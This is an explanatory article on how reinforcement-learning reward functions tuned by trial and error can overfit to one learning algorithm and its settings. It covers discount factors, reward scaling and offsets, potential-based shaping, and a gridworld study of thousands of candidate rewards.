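# Reward functions tuned by trial and error to one learning algorithm and its settings

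## How a tuned reward differs from the task it stands for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour over many attempts using a reward, a number that rates what happens after each action. A person usually writes the formula for the reward. The first version is rarely right, so the person trains the program with it, looks at the resulting behaviour, changes the formula and trains again until satisfied. This process fits the formula to one learning algorithm and its settings, and the formula may work badly with others. Research on this side effect is recent. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) described the consequences of the practice as almost completely unexamined.

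### Reward, return and learner

In a simple example, a robot arm has to press a button. The agent is the program that controls the arm, reading the positions of the joints and sending a command to the motors several times a second. Training produces the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick a command in each situation. The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a number at each step. The simplest one for this task gives 1 at the step when the button goes down and 0 at every other step.

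The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards weighted down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, a press at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61 and a press at step 100 gives about 0.37, so pressing sooner earns a higher return. Small changes in γ have a large effect on how much later rewards count. Knox calculates this effect in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* for a system that takes ten steps a second. At γ = 0.9, a reward about 2 seconds away loses nine-tenths of its weight. At 0.99 the same loss takes 23 seconds, and at 0.999 it takes nearly four minutes.

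Here, a learner means a learning algorithm together with its hyperparameters and training budget. Hyperparameters are settings that a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the program's estimates. A learning context is a learner plus the environment and discount factor it trains with. The designer judges the trained agent by a task metric, which for the arm is the share of attempts in which the button goes down. With the plain 0-or-1 reward, the reward and the task metric agree almost exactly.

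### Why designers give up the obvious reward

The plain reward is hard to learn from because it is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If none of the first few thousand attempts hits the button, they all earn a return of zero, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one movement to another. Even after a lucky press, it has to work out which of the hundred or so preceding commands caused it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for cars, where much of the value of a drive comes at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that produced it.

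So designers write a dense reward, which gives an informative number at most steps. For the arm, this might be a penalty that shrinks as the gripper nears the button, plus a bonus for contact. Terms like these, which guide learning but are not part of the task metric, are called shaping.

A designer can write many different rewards for the same task, and they do not work equally well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, includes an example involving a button. A language model wrote eight rewards for the task, all of which passed an initial check, and the researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, though this is one illustrative run and luck may account for some of the spread.

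Shaping can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Knox gives the example of an agent that should reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival, the return is the negative of the travel time, so the agent maximises it by arriving as soon as possible. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal shows the agent which way to go, but also lets it earn more by never arriving. It can step back and forth near the goal and collect +1 on every second move forever, whereas it collects nothing more once it arrives.

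Researchers know ways to add shaping without changing which policy is best, including the classic method by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, but they do not seem to use them much, at least in driving. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving used reward shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. They examined eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight discussed any guarantee that the shaping was harmless.

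### Tuning by trial and error

Designers can rarely work out from theory how large the contact bonus should be relative to the penalty for distance, so they use trial and error. They propose a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does or compute the task metric, revise the reward, and repeat. Each round requires a full training run, which makes the process slow and compute-intensive, as the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. This is one reason to expect designers to do all their tuning with a single learner.

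The existing surveys are small, but they all suggest that trial and error is common. Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% reported trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey as finding that 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. (No whole number out of 24 gives 89%, so some respondents probably skipped that question.) Knox and colleagues learned from correspondence with authors how eight of the 19 driving papers had arrived at their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, typically by adjusting the weights in a sum of terms until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error is only suspected for the other eleven, and for fields beyond driving Knox and colleagues relied on informal conversations. Still, it would be surprising if the true share were low.

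Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error tuning for shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, because those terms are part of the solution and do not change the problem. They also accept it when watching the agent teaches the designer something new about what the task requires. They object to the common case, in which one formula both defines the problem and helps the agent learn, and the designer adjusts it to help one candidate solution.

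### The reward design problem

Trial and error involves two scores. The algorithm maximises the return, and the designer decides whether to stop by looking at the task metric. Written as an optimisation, the designer's side of it is

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

R is a candidate reward function, and A is the learner. A(R) is the result of training the learner on R, and F is the task metric that scores that result. 𝔼 is the average over sources of randomness, such as random starting positions. Ma and colleagues call this the reward design problem. It is also called the optimal reward problem, the title of Sorg's (2011) dissertation on it.

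The distinction between R and F goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Their starting point was animal learning. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal learns from signals such as hunger, thirst and pain rather than from its number of descendants. Singh and colleagues therefore separated a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function that drives its learning, and asked which reward leads to the highest fitness.

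In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many of them beat every reward based on hunger alone. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Performance fell quickly when this penalty was larger or smaller. Agents with a much larger penalty avoided thirst but ate too little.

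The most literal reward in the experiment, a positive value for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because their learner's estimates of the value of each action all started near zero. If ordinary steps give a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward of zero for ordinary steps doesn't have this effect. If they are right, part of the advantage of a negative reward came from the learner's starting estimates and had nothing to do with food or water.

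In the formula, the best reward can depend on the learner, because changing A changes A(R) for every R, and a different R may then score highest. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, showed this by varying one setting, the number of steps ahead their agent could plan. The agent searched three dead-end corridors for worms, and the designer's goal was the number of worms eaten. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently. At depth 0 the agent moved at random, so the reward made no difference. From depth 8 upwards it could plan a route to a worm from anywhere on the grid, and the reward for eating alone did as well as any combination. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of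 planning.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the less limited a learner is, the less a designer gains from giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own goal, F. A perfect optimiser could use F itself as its reward. Designers depart from F because their learners are limited, and those limits differ from one learner to another.

Two designers with the same task and the same learner could also settle on different rewards just because they use F to score different things. Singh and colleagues score the agent's entire history, including the clumsy early part, which favors rewards that help the agent learn quickly. When Ma and colleagues compare finished rewards, they score ten snapshots of the policy, taken at fixed intervals during each training run, and keep the highest score, so a slow start doesn't hurt a reward's score if a later snapshot does well.

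### Reward overfitting

If the best reward depends on the learner, a designer who tunes with one learner runs a risk familiar from the rest of machine learning. A model can fit its training examples closely and then do badly on new ones, which is overfitting. Booth and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards. Let D stand for the full range of learning contexts of interest and D₁ for the one or more contexts in which the designer did the tuning. Write π(R, D) for the policies that result from training on reward R in contexts D, and F for the task metric as before. A reward R₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is some alternative R₂ for which

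$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi(R_1, D_1))\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi(R_2, D_1))\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi(R_1, D))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi(R_2, D))\big]$$

R₁ outperforms R₂ in the learning contexts the designer tested but does worse than R₂ over the wider range. In the analogy to overfitting, reward functions correspond to models and learning contexts to examples, so a designer who has tuned only with PPO at one setting has a single training example.

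Suppose the arm presses the button in 90% of attempts with reward A and 80% with reward B, both under the designer's usual learner. The designer keeps A. If the averages over a broad range of algorithms and settings are 30% for A and 60% for B, then A is overfit. (These figures are invented.)

The definition depends on what goes into D, and there is no agreed list. Someone who will only ever train with one learner in one environment can reasonably regard a close fit as good. The definition also sets no minimum size for the gap. The reward that is best in the tuning context counts as overfit if any other reward does better across D, which must happen very often. How much performance drops when the learner changes is therefore more useful to know than whether a reward counts as overfit. Booth and colleagues concede that it is also a simplification to treat designers as sampling learning contexts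 independently, since someone who has just tried one algorithm is more likely to adjust its settings next than to switch to another.

A tuned reward can mislead research even when nobody deploys the agent. Knox and colleagues warn that if a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison favours the team's algorithm. Booth and colleagues extend the worry to ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was helping. Performance may drop only because the reward was fitted to the complete version.

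### An invalid reward is a different fault

A reward is valid, or encodes the task, if the best possible policy under it is also best by the task metric. Changing the learner cannot fix an invalid reward. The +1 for each step towards the goal is invalid because the best policy under it never reaches the goal, and a stronger learner would only find that policy more reliably.

A reward can be overfit even when it ranks policies correctly. Multiplying every reward for the arm by 100 doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a valid reward stays valid. Yet Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate may keep an algorithm from converging within its training budget. The plain 0-or-1 reward is also valid, since it encodes the task about as well as any formula could, but many learners will make no progress with it. A reward can also be both invalid and overfit,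 and Booth and colleagues found both faults when they gave practitioners a small grid task.

A reward can be valid without ranking all behaviour correctly. Knox describes a driving reward of +1 per stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes earns +3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Of nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check, seven likewise ranked crashing halfway through a drive above staying parked. This ranking is alarming, but it does not prove the rewards invalid, since the best policy under them may still be to arrive without crashing.

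Whether a reward function matches its task also depends on the discount factor, γ. In another of Knox's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 immediately and a loop that gives a reward of 2 one step later. The first loop is better if γ is below 0.5 and the second if it is above, even though the reward function is the same. A reward function can therefore be judged valid or invalid only together with a discount factor, so Booth and colleagues tested each practitioner's reward function with the γ that practitioner had chosen.

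Trial and error does not clearly show whether a reward is invalid or just hard to learn from, because the designer sees only the policy that training reached. A valid reward looks broken if the learner never gets near its optimum. An invalid reward can look fine for the same reason, until someone trains for longer. Knox and colleagues suspect that people typically do train longer once they have picked their final reward. Booth and colleagues checked validity in a small grid by calculating the best policy directly from a complete description of the environment, without using the learner. Nobody can do that calculation exactly for a robot arm with continuous joints and a camera.

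## Why the same reward can suit one learner and fail another

Some of a learner's settings change which policy earns the highest return, while others change only how easily the learner finds that policy. The remedies differ, so it helps to consider each setting separately.

A small invented example shows most of the effects. An agent in a corridor can stay at the near end and receive a reward of 0.5 at every step, or walk k steps to the far end and then receive 1 at every step. The walk itself gives no reward, and the run never ends.

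### The discount factor

An agent that stays forever earns 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − γ). An agent that walks earns nothing for k steps and 1 per step after that, which adds up to γᵏ/(1 − γ). Walking therefore wins only if

$$\gamma^{k} > 0.5$$

For k = 3 this requires a γ above 0.794, and for k = 9 a γ above 0.926.

| γ | Return from staying | Return from walking 3 steps | Return from walking 9 steps | Best policy |
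|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 97.0 | 91.4 | Walk, at either distance |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.56 | 0.67 | Walk 3 steps but not 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.004 | Stay |

With the far end nine steps away, the same reward function favours walking at γ = 0.99 and staying at γ = 0.8. More training at 0.8 would not help. A designer who wants the agent at the far end would probably cut the reward for staying, and would find by trial and error that at γ = 0.8 it has to be below about 0.13 (0.8⁹ is 0.134). At γ = 0.99, anything below 0.91 would work. In this example, a reward tuned at 0.8 also works at 0.99, but one tuned at 0.99 may fail at 0.8.

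Since γ changes the best policy, it looks like part of the task, which nobody should adjust for convenience. But γ is also a learning aid. Many algorithms learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the simplest of these algorithms, updates its estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

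Here η is the learning rate and s′ is the next state. The update relies on another estimate, the Q-value of the next state, and γ sets how much of its error passes back. If every update adds an error of ε in the same direction, the errors can build up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 5ε at γ = 0.8. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe both roles of γ in *AdaGamma* and argue that when the designer cares about the undiscounted total, a γ below 1 is a compromise between bias and variance rather than a property of the task.

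The compromise can work badly. In one of their comparisons on a simulated humanoid, an automatic method lowered γ to 0.9, and the agent's total reward was 616, against 5,371 with an ordinary fixed γ. On a navigation task, the same method did almost as well as the fixed γ (27.3 against 27.8). We can't tell from these totals which of γ's two roles caused the differences, because lowering γ changes both the objective and the updates.

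Knox recommends distinguishing the discount factor that defines the problem from the one the algorithm uses. The algorithm's γ should be no higher than the problem's, and in the deep learning papers he has seen it is usually at most 0.99. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers working on Atari games train agents on discounted returns but report undiscounted scores, and asks them to state both values of γ. Scored without discounting over a long run, a corridor agent that learns perfectly at γ = 0.8 would get about half the achievable total when the far end is nine steps away.

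### Scale

As with the robot arm, multiplying every reward by a positive constant c leaves the best policy unchanged. If an agent keeps its Q-values in a table that starts at zero and mostly picks the action with the highest value, its learning also stays the same, because every entry is c times larger throughout training and the agent makes the same choices.

Neural networks are more sensitive. Many algorithms adjust the policy's parameters θ along the gradient of the expected return J, and scaling the rewards scales that gradient:

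$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, c\, \nabla_{\theta} J$$

With plain gradient steps, multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect on the policy's updates as multiplying the learning rate by 100. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows for one family of methods that when rewards are multiplied by c, dividing the learning rate by c restores the original updates. If large rewards and a high learning rate combine badly, as Booth and colleagues speculate, this may be why.

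Scale also matters if the algorithm adds its own terms to the reward. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common choice for robot control, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. At each step it values r + αH, where H is the entropy and α its weight. With scaled rewards this becomes

$$c\,r + \alpha H = c\left(r + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,H\right)$$

In soft actor-critic (SAC), multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the entropy weight α by ten. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with α = 1. The policy that maximises reward plus weighted entropy picks the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to more than 99.99%, and multiplying them by 0.1 lowers it to 52.5%. Rescaling changes the policy SAC is trained to find, even though the policy that is best by reward alone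 stays the same. Many versions of SAC adjust α during training to hold the entropy near a target, which should undo much of the effect of rescaling.

A third problem arises with critics, the networks that estimate returns, if they can only represent values between two fixed limits. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, use a critic of this kind and note that the limits are two more hyperparameters. Ignoring the details, the best estimate such a critic can give of a scaled value is

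$$\hat{Q} = \min\big(v_{\max},\ \max(v_{\min},\ cQ)\big)$$

If the critic's value estimates are limited to between −10 and 10, they can distinguish a return of 5 from a return of 8. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises those returns to 50 and 80, and the critic estimates both as 10.

Scores vary widely between Atari games, and Castro describes the standard practice of clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one learning rate suits all the games. The agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Unlike multiplication by a constant, clipping can change the best policy. Knox gives the example of a driving reward with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping changes the collision reward to −1, so a car that arrives in 60% of its drives and crashes in the rest gets a higher average reward than a parked car.

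### Offsets and starting values

Adding a constant b to every reward in the corridor adds b/(1 − γ) to every return, so the best policy stays the same, but the values can change a lot. A reward of −1 at every step gives a return of −100 at γ = 0.99 and −5 at γ = 0.8. Values that start at zero have much further to fall at 0.99, and each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. In a single state whose only action leads back to it with a reward of −1, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 2,300 updates to get within 10% of −100, but only 114 to get within 10% of −5.

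The starting values also steer exploration in the meantime. If every Q-value starts at the same number Q₀, the update rule raises an action's estimate after its first try only if

$$r > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive this condition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With Q₀ = 0, a negative reward therefore pushes the agent to try new actions, which is the effect Singh and colleagues suspected in the food-and-water grid. A positive reward makes the first action the agent tries look better than the rest, so the agent tends to repeat it.

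Two learners with the same task can need reward offsets of opposite sign. Sun and colleagues show that adding b to every reward has the same effect as lowering all the learner's starting values by b/(1 − γ). The argument carries over to deep learning because a new network's estimates usually begin near zero, whatever the rewards are. In a maze with a single reward of +1 at the exit, subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning find the exit much sooner and outperform a method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states. For offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience and can't test its estimates, they recommend a positive offset, which keeps the estimates for unrecorded actions low.

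All this assumes that the run doesn't end early. If an episode stops after T steps, the constant contributes

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

which depends on T, so the agent can gain by making the episode longer or shorter. Knox states the condition for safety: from each state, all possible trajectories must have the same length. Tasks with goals or failures usually break it. In Cart Pole, a standard test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets +1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Subtract 2 from every reward and the best policy is to fail as soon as possible.

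Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues leave out this condition. Giving the last step of an episode an offset of b/(1 − γ) instead of b fixes the problem. With b = −1 and γ = 0.99, the last offset is −100, which equals the discounted total of −1 per step forever, so the agent no longer avoids any penalty by ending early. The last offset depends on γ, so someone who changes γ has to change the reward as well.

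### Potential-based shaping

The repair is a special case of the safe shaping method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted sum of these rewards over T steps is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

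because everything in between cancels. If Φ is zero in the states where episodes end, or if the run goes on forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over its starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. The classical theorem covers a Φ that stays fixed throughout training, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes.

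The cancellation works only if the γ in F is the agent's own γ. Write γ_F for the value in the shaping formula:

$$\gamma_F\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_F-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed part does not change which policy is optimal. The last term adds a reward at every step, proportional to the potential of the state the agent reaches. If γ_F is larger than γ and Φ is positive, this term rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states.

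Suppose a robot has a plug almost in its socket, at Φ = 0.9. It can hold still or push. With probability p the plug goes in, which earns 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the robot drops the plug for good and Φ falls to 0. Without shaping, pushing is better than holding still whenever p is above zero, and matched shaping preserves this. If the designer wrote F with a discount of 0.99 and someone trains at γ = 0.9, pushing is better only if p is above 0.81. With no discount in F, p has to be above 0.9.

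*EvIL* (2024) uses the form without a discount, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which preserves the best policy there because the returns are undiscounted too. A designer who copies it into an ordinary discounted learner loses that guarantee. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, analyse this mistake for rewards based on a model's estimate of a robot's progress, and conclude that the agent will prefer a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt at finishing. On three real-robot tasks, removing their policy-invariant shaping cut the success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots stalled in nearly finished states. The discount may not explain the whole drop, since the naive reward they describe also has no separate bonus for success. Rewards written by language models can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount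 correction and that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes.

Even with a matched γ, the guarantee covers only the best policy. A bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a learner with a table, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting Q-values, so Φ can help or mislead the learner like any other starting guess.

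How well a given Φ works also depends on γ. Suppose the agent moves forward from a state with Φ = 0.5 to one with Φ = 0.6. At γ = 0.99 it receives 0.594 − 0.5 = +0.094. At γ = 0.8 it receives 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.02, a penalty for moving forward. The sums still cancel over the whole run, but an agent whose table starts at zero will at first avoid the step.

Müller and Kudenko tested how starting values interact with an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, on a 25-by-25 grid. A Q-learning agent whose table started at zero converged fast, but agents that started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko also ran a grid experiment with a reward only at the goal. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and added a constant to the potential, which shifts the reward on every step except the last. For each starting value, the agent learned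 the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the shift that matched that value.

They then tried such shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, where a car gets −1 per step until it reaches a hilltop, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and +1, and +1, which cancels the −1, worked best. In Cart Pole, where the reward is +1 per step, positive shifts left the agent scoring close to zero, while zero and negative shifts worked better than no shaping. A shift that suits one task's rewards can therefore ruin learning in another, even though all such shifts are harmless in theory.

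PPO, which learns differently, is also sensitive to the choice of potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only the squares around them. In one version, the agent has to find the single gap in a line of lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest walkable path. They scored each run by its success rate averaged over training. With a seven-by-seven view on the lava grid, the path potential scored 0.84 and the plain reward 0.56, a borderline significant difference. The straight-line potential scored 0.45, which is not clearly different from the plain reward. They also tried a bonus that rewards getting closer but has no penalty for moving away, so it is not potential-based. The agent did not learn the task in any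 of the 20 runs with this bonus.

Shaping also made the agents fall into the lava more often early on. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The theory requires a potential of zero in states that end an episode, including lava, and the potentials are negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the difference cancels, so stepping into lava is never the best choice, but an untrained agent responds to the immediate reward.

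One failure remains unexplained. On the grid without lava, with a five-by-five view, three of ten runs with the path potential never learned, while all ten runs with the plain reward did. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, because a negative potential gives a small reward for standing still. This does not seem to be the whole cause, because two of ten runs still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. They suggest that the critic may not work well with such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards in their software may interfere. Ten runs per condition are too few to conclude much more.

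### Exploration and training length

In the corridor, a learner can miss the best policy even when γ is high enough. Suppose γ = 0.99, all Q-values start at zero, and the agent takes a random action one time in ten and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. It soon learns that staying earns a reward. Once this value has spread to the neighbouring squares, going back has the highest Q-value in every square on the way, so the agent steps outward only when it picks that action at random. With two actions to choose from, the chance is 0.05 per step. Three outward steps in a row happen once in 8,000 attempts, and nine in a row about once in 500 billion.

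Subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this. The agent now receives -0.5 for staying, -1 for walking and 0 at the far end. The best policy is the same because the run never ends, but everything the agent tries near the start now looks worse than what it hasn't tried, so it explores farther along the corridor. A designer who found this offset by trial and error might think the corridor requires it. A learner with starting values of 100, or with a better way of exploring, would have succeeded with the original reward.

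The agent also has to reach the far end more than once. In this form of Q-learning, the higher reward affects estimates one square further back on each trip, so with nine steps to walk, the estimate at the near end doesn't reflect that reward until the tenth trip. If training stops before then, the agent still stays where it is.

Castro lists Atari experiments ranging from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and cites work showing that the ranking of algorithms can change with the length of training. The ranking of rewards presumably can too. On the grid without lava, with the five-by-five view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that the straight-line potential lowered the average success rate during training from 94% to 82%. By the end of three million steps, the two success rates had nearly converged, at 93% with the potential and 96% without it.

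## The gridworld experiment: 5,196 rewards under different settings and algorithms

Booth and colleagues tried to measure how often a reward that suits one learner fails with another, which small examples don't show. They trained agents on thousands of rewards for one small task, then changed the settings or the algorithm and checked which rewards still worked.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task is a modified version of the food-and-water grid of Singh and colleagues. The agent spends 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and some walls that block the way. At each step, the agent moves in one of four directions, eats, or drinks.

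Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It removes the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. It removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and walks back. If it reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it gets about ten meals before it has to leave. On a six-by-six grid, the food and water are 5 steps apart in the easiest placement, so the chance of completing the walk without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the hardest placement they are 16 steps apart, and the chance is 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. By a rough calculation from these rules, a perfect agent is sated for nearly 80 steps per episode in the easiest placement and about 20 in the hardest. Each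 new agent gets a random placement and keeps it throughout training.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d]:

| Number | The agent receives it when it is |
|---|---|
| a | hungry and thirsty |
| b | hungry and not thirsty |
| c | not hungry and thirsty |
| d | not hungry and not thirsty |

The plain task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The reward can't depend on the agent's location, so a designer can't reward steps towards the food. That leaves much less room for shaping than in most real tasks.

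### What they trained

Booth and colleagues used Q-learning with a table for the experiments on settings. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, which gives 6,561 combinations. They then removed rewards under which being hungry and not thirsty gives at least as much reward as either sated state, since an agent could maximise such a reward by standing at the water and drinking forever. They report that 5,196 rewards remained, but the rule as printed leaves 3,996, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The rule removes only the most obvious faults, so some of the remaining rewards are probably invalid too.

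The experiment trained ten agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. It also compared learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. The standard settings were a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05.

Neural networks made the same search too slow. One training run took about 3 minutes with DDQN, a refinement of DQN, about 7 with PPO, and 8 to 9 with A2C (advantage actor-critic). PPO and A2C both learn a policy and a critic together. Ten A2C runs for each of the 5,196 rewards would keep one machine busy for about ten months. The researchers therefore compared the algorithms on 107 rewards that practitioners had written in a separate study, all of them valid at least when food and water were in adjacent corners. For each reward, they trained ten agents with each of PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning for 5,000 episodes on the six-by-six grid.

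The paper reports scores as totals over all of training, such as 94,000. The scores below are divided by the number of episodes to give the average number of sated steps per episode, which is easier to read. For repeat runs, they are based on the midpoints of the printed intervals.

Because the totals include every training episode, they favour fast learning, as the fitness scores of Singh and colleagues did. An agent that has no sated steps for the first half of training and 60 per episode afterwards scores 30, the same as an agent that reaches 30 almost at once and never improves. A designer who plans to use only the finished policy would greatly prefer the first agent.

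### Rewards that work in one context and fail in another

The first hypothesis was that some rewards do well in one learning context and badly in another. As an example of what would count, Booth and colleagues suggest a reward in the top quarter in one context and the bottom quarter in another. With thousands of rewards and only ten agents each, some will show a large gap by luck. They therefore took the rewards with the largest gaps and trained 1,000 new agents on each in both contexts. All the gaps they retested in this way held up. Four of them were:

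| Reward | Context where it works | Score | Context where it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | γ = 0.8 | 47 | γ = 0.99 | 6 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | γ = 0.5 | 48 | γ = 0.99 | 4 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | γ = 0.99 | 50 | γ = 0.5 | 5 |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | learning rate 0.05 | 39 | learning rate 0.25 | 14 |

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives the agent −1 at every step when it is hungry or thirsty. It fails at the higher discount factor, γ = 0.99, even though the task requires planning ahead. This is probably because the Q-values have to fall much further at that discount factor, so 2,000 episodes are not enough to learn them.

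The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] fails in the opposite direction and for a different reason. A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty and 0.1 per step while not thirsty, so drinking lowers its reward until it eats. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away keeps only 3% of its weight, which is too little to make up for the extra penalty. The best policy is then to stay thirsty and never eat, so the reward is invalid at γ = 0.5. The comparisons across γ therefore mix rewards that became hard to learn from with rewards that came to define a different task. The comparison across learning rates doesn't have this problem, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

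The most striking difference between algorithms was for the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over ten agents it scored 46 with DDQN and 0.02 with A2C, or about one sated step every 50 episodes. When Booth and colleagues trained another 30 agents with each algorithm, the scores were 28 and 3. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but it had fallen from 46 steps to 25. Some shrinkage is unsurprising, because this reward had the highest DDQN score of all 107, so its first ten agents had probably been lucky, perhaps in where their food and water were.

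A2C may have failed here because the reward function gives 0.2 per step for being hungry and not thirsty. An agent can collect this reward indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking. The paper doesn't report what the failed agents did.

The printed 90% intervals for this pair are also too narrow. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires all scores to fall within a fixed range. The widths of the intervals imply a range of at most 225,000, but DDQN averaged 232,055 in the first ten runs, and some Q-learning totals reached about 300,000. The paper's Mann–Whitney test is better evidence for the difference because it compares ranks and doesn't require such a range.

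A2C did badly with almost every reward, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about particular ones. According to plots in the appendix, the reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] was among A2C's nine best but scored only about 12, so at least 98 of the 107 rewards did no better. With Q-learning, the same reward scored about 60. Booth and colleagues assume that the learners they compare can generally learn the task, which is doubtful for A2C at these settings.

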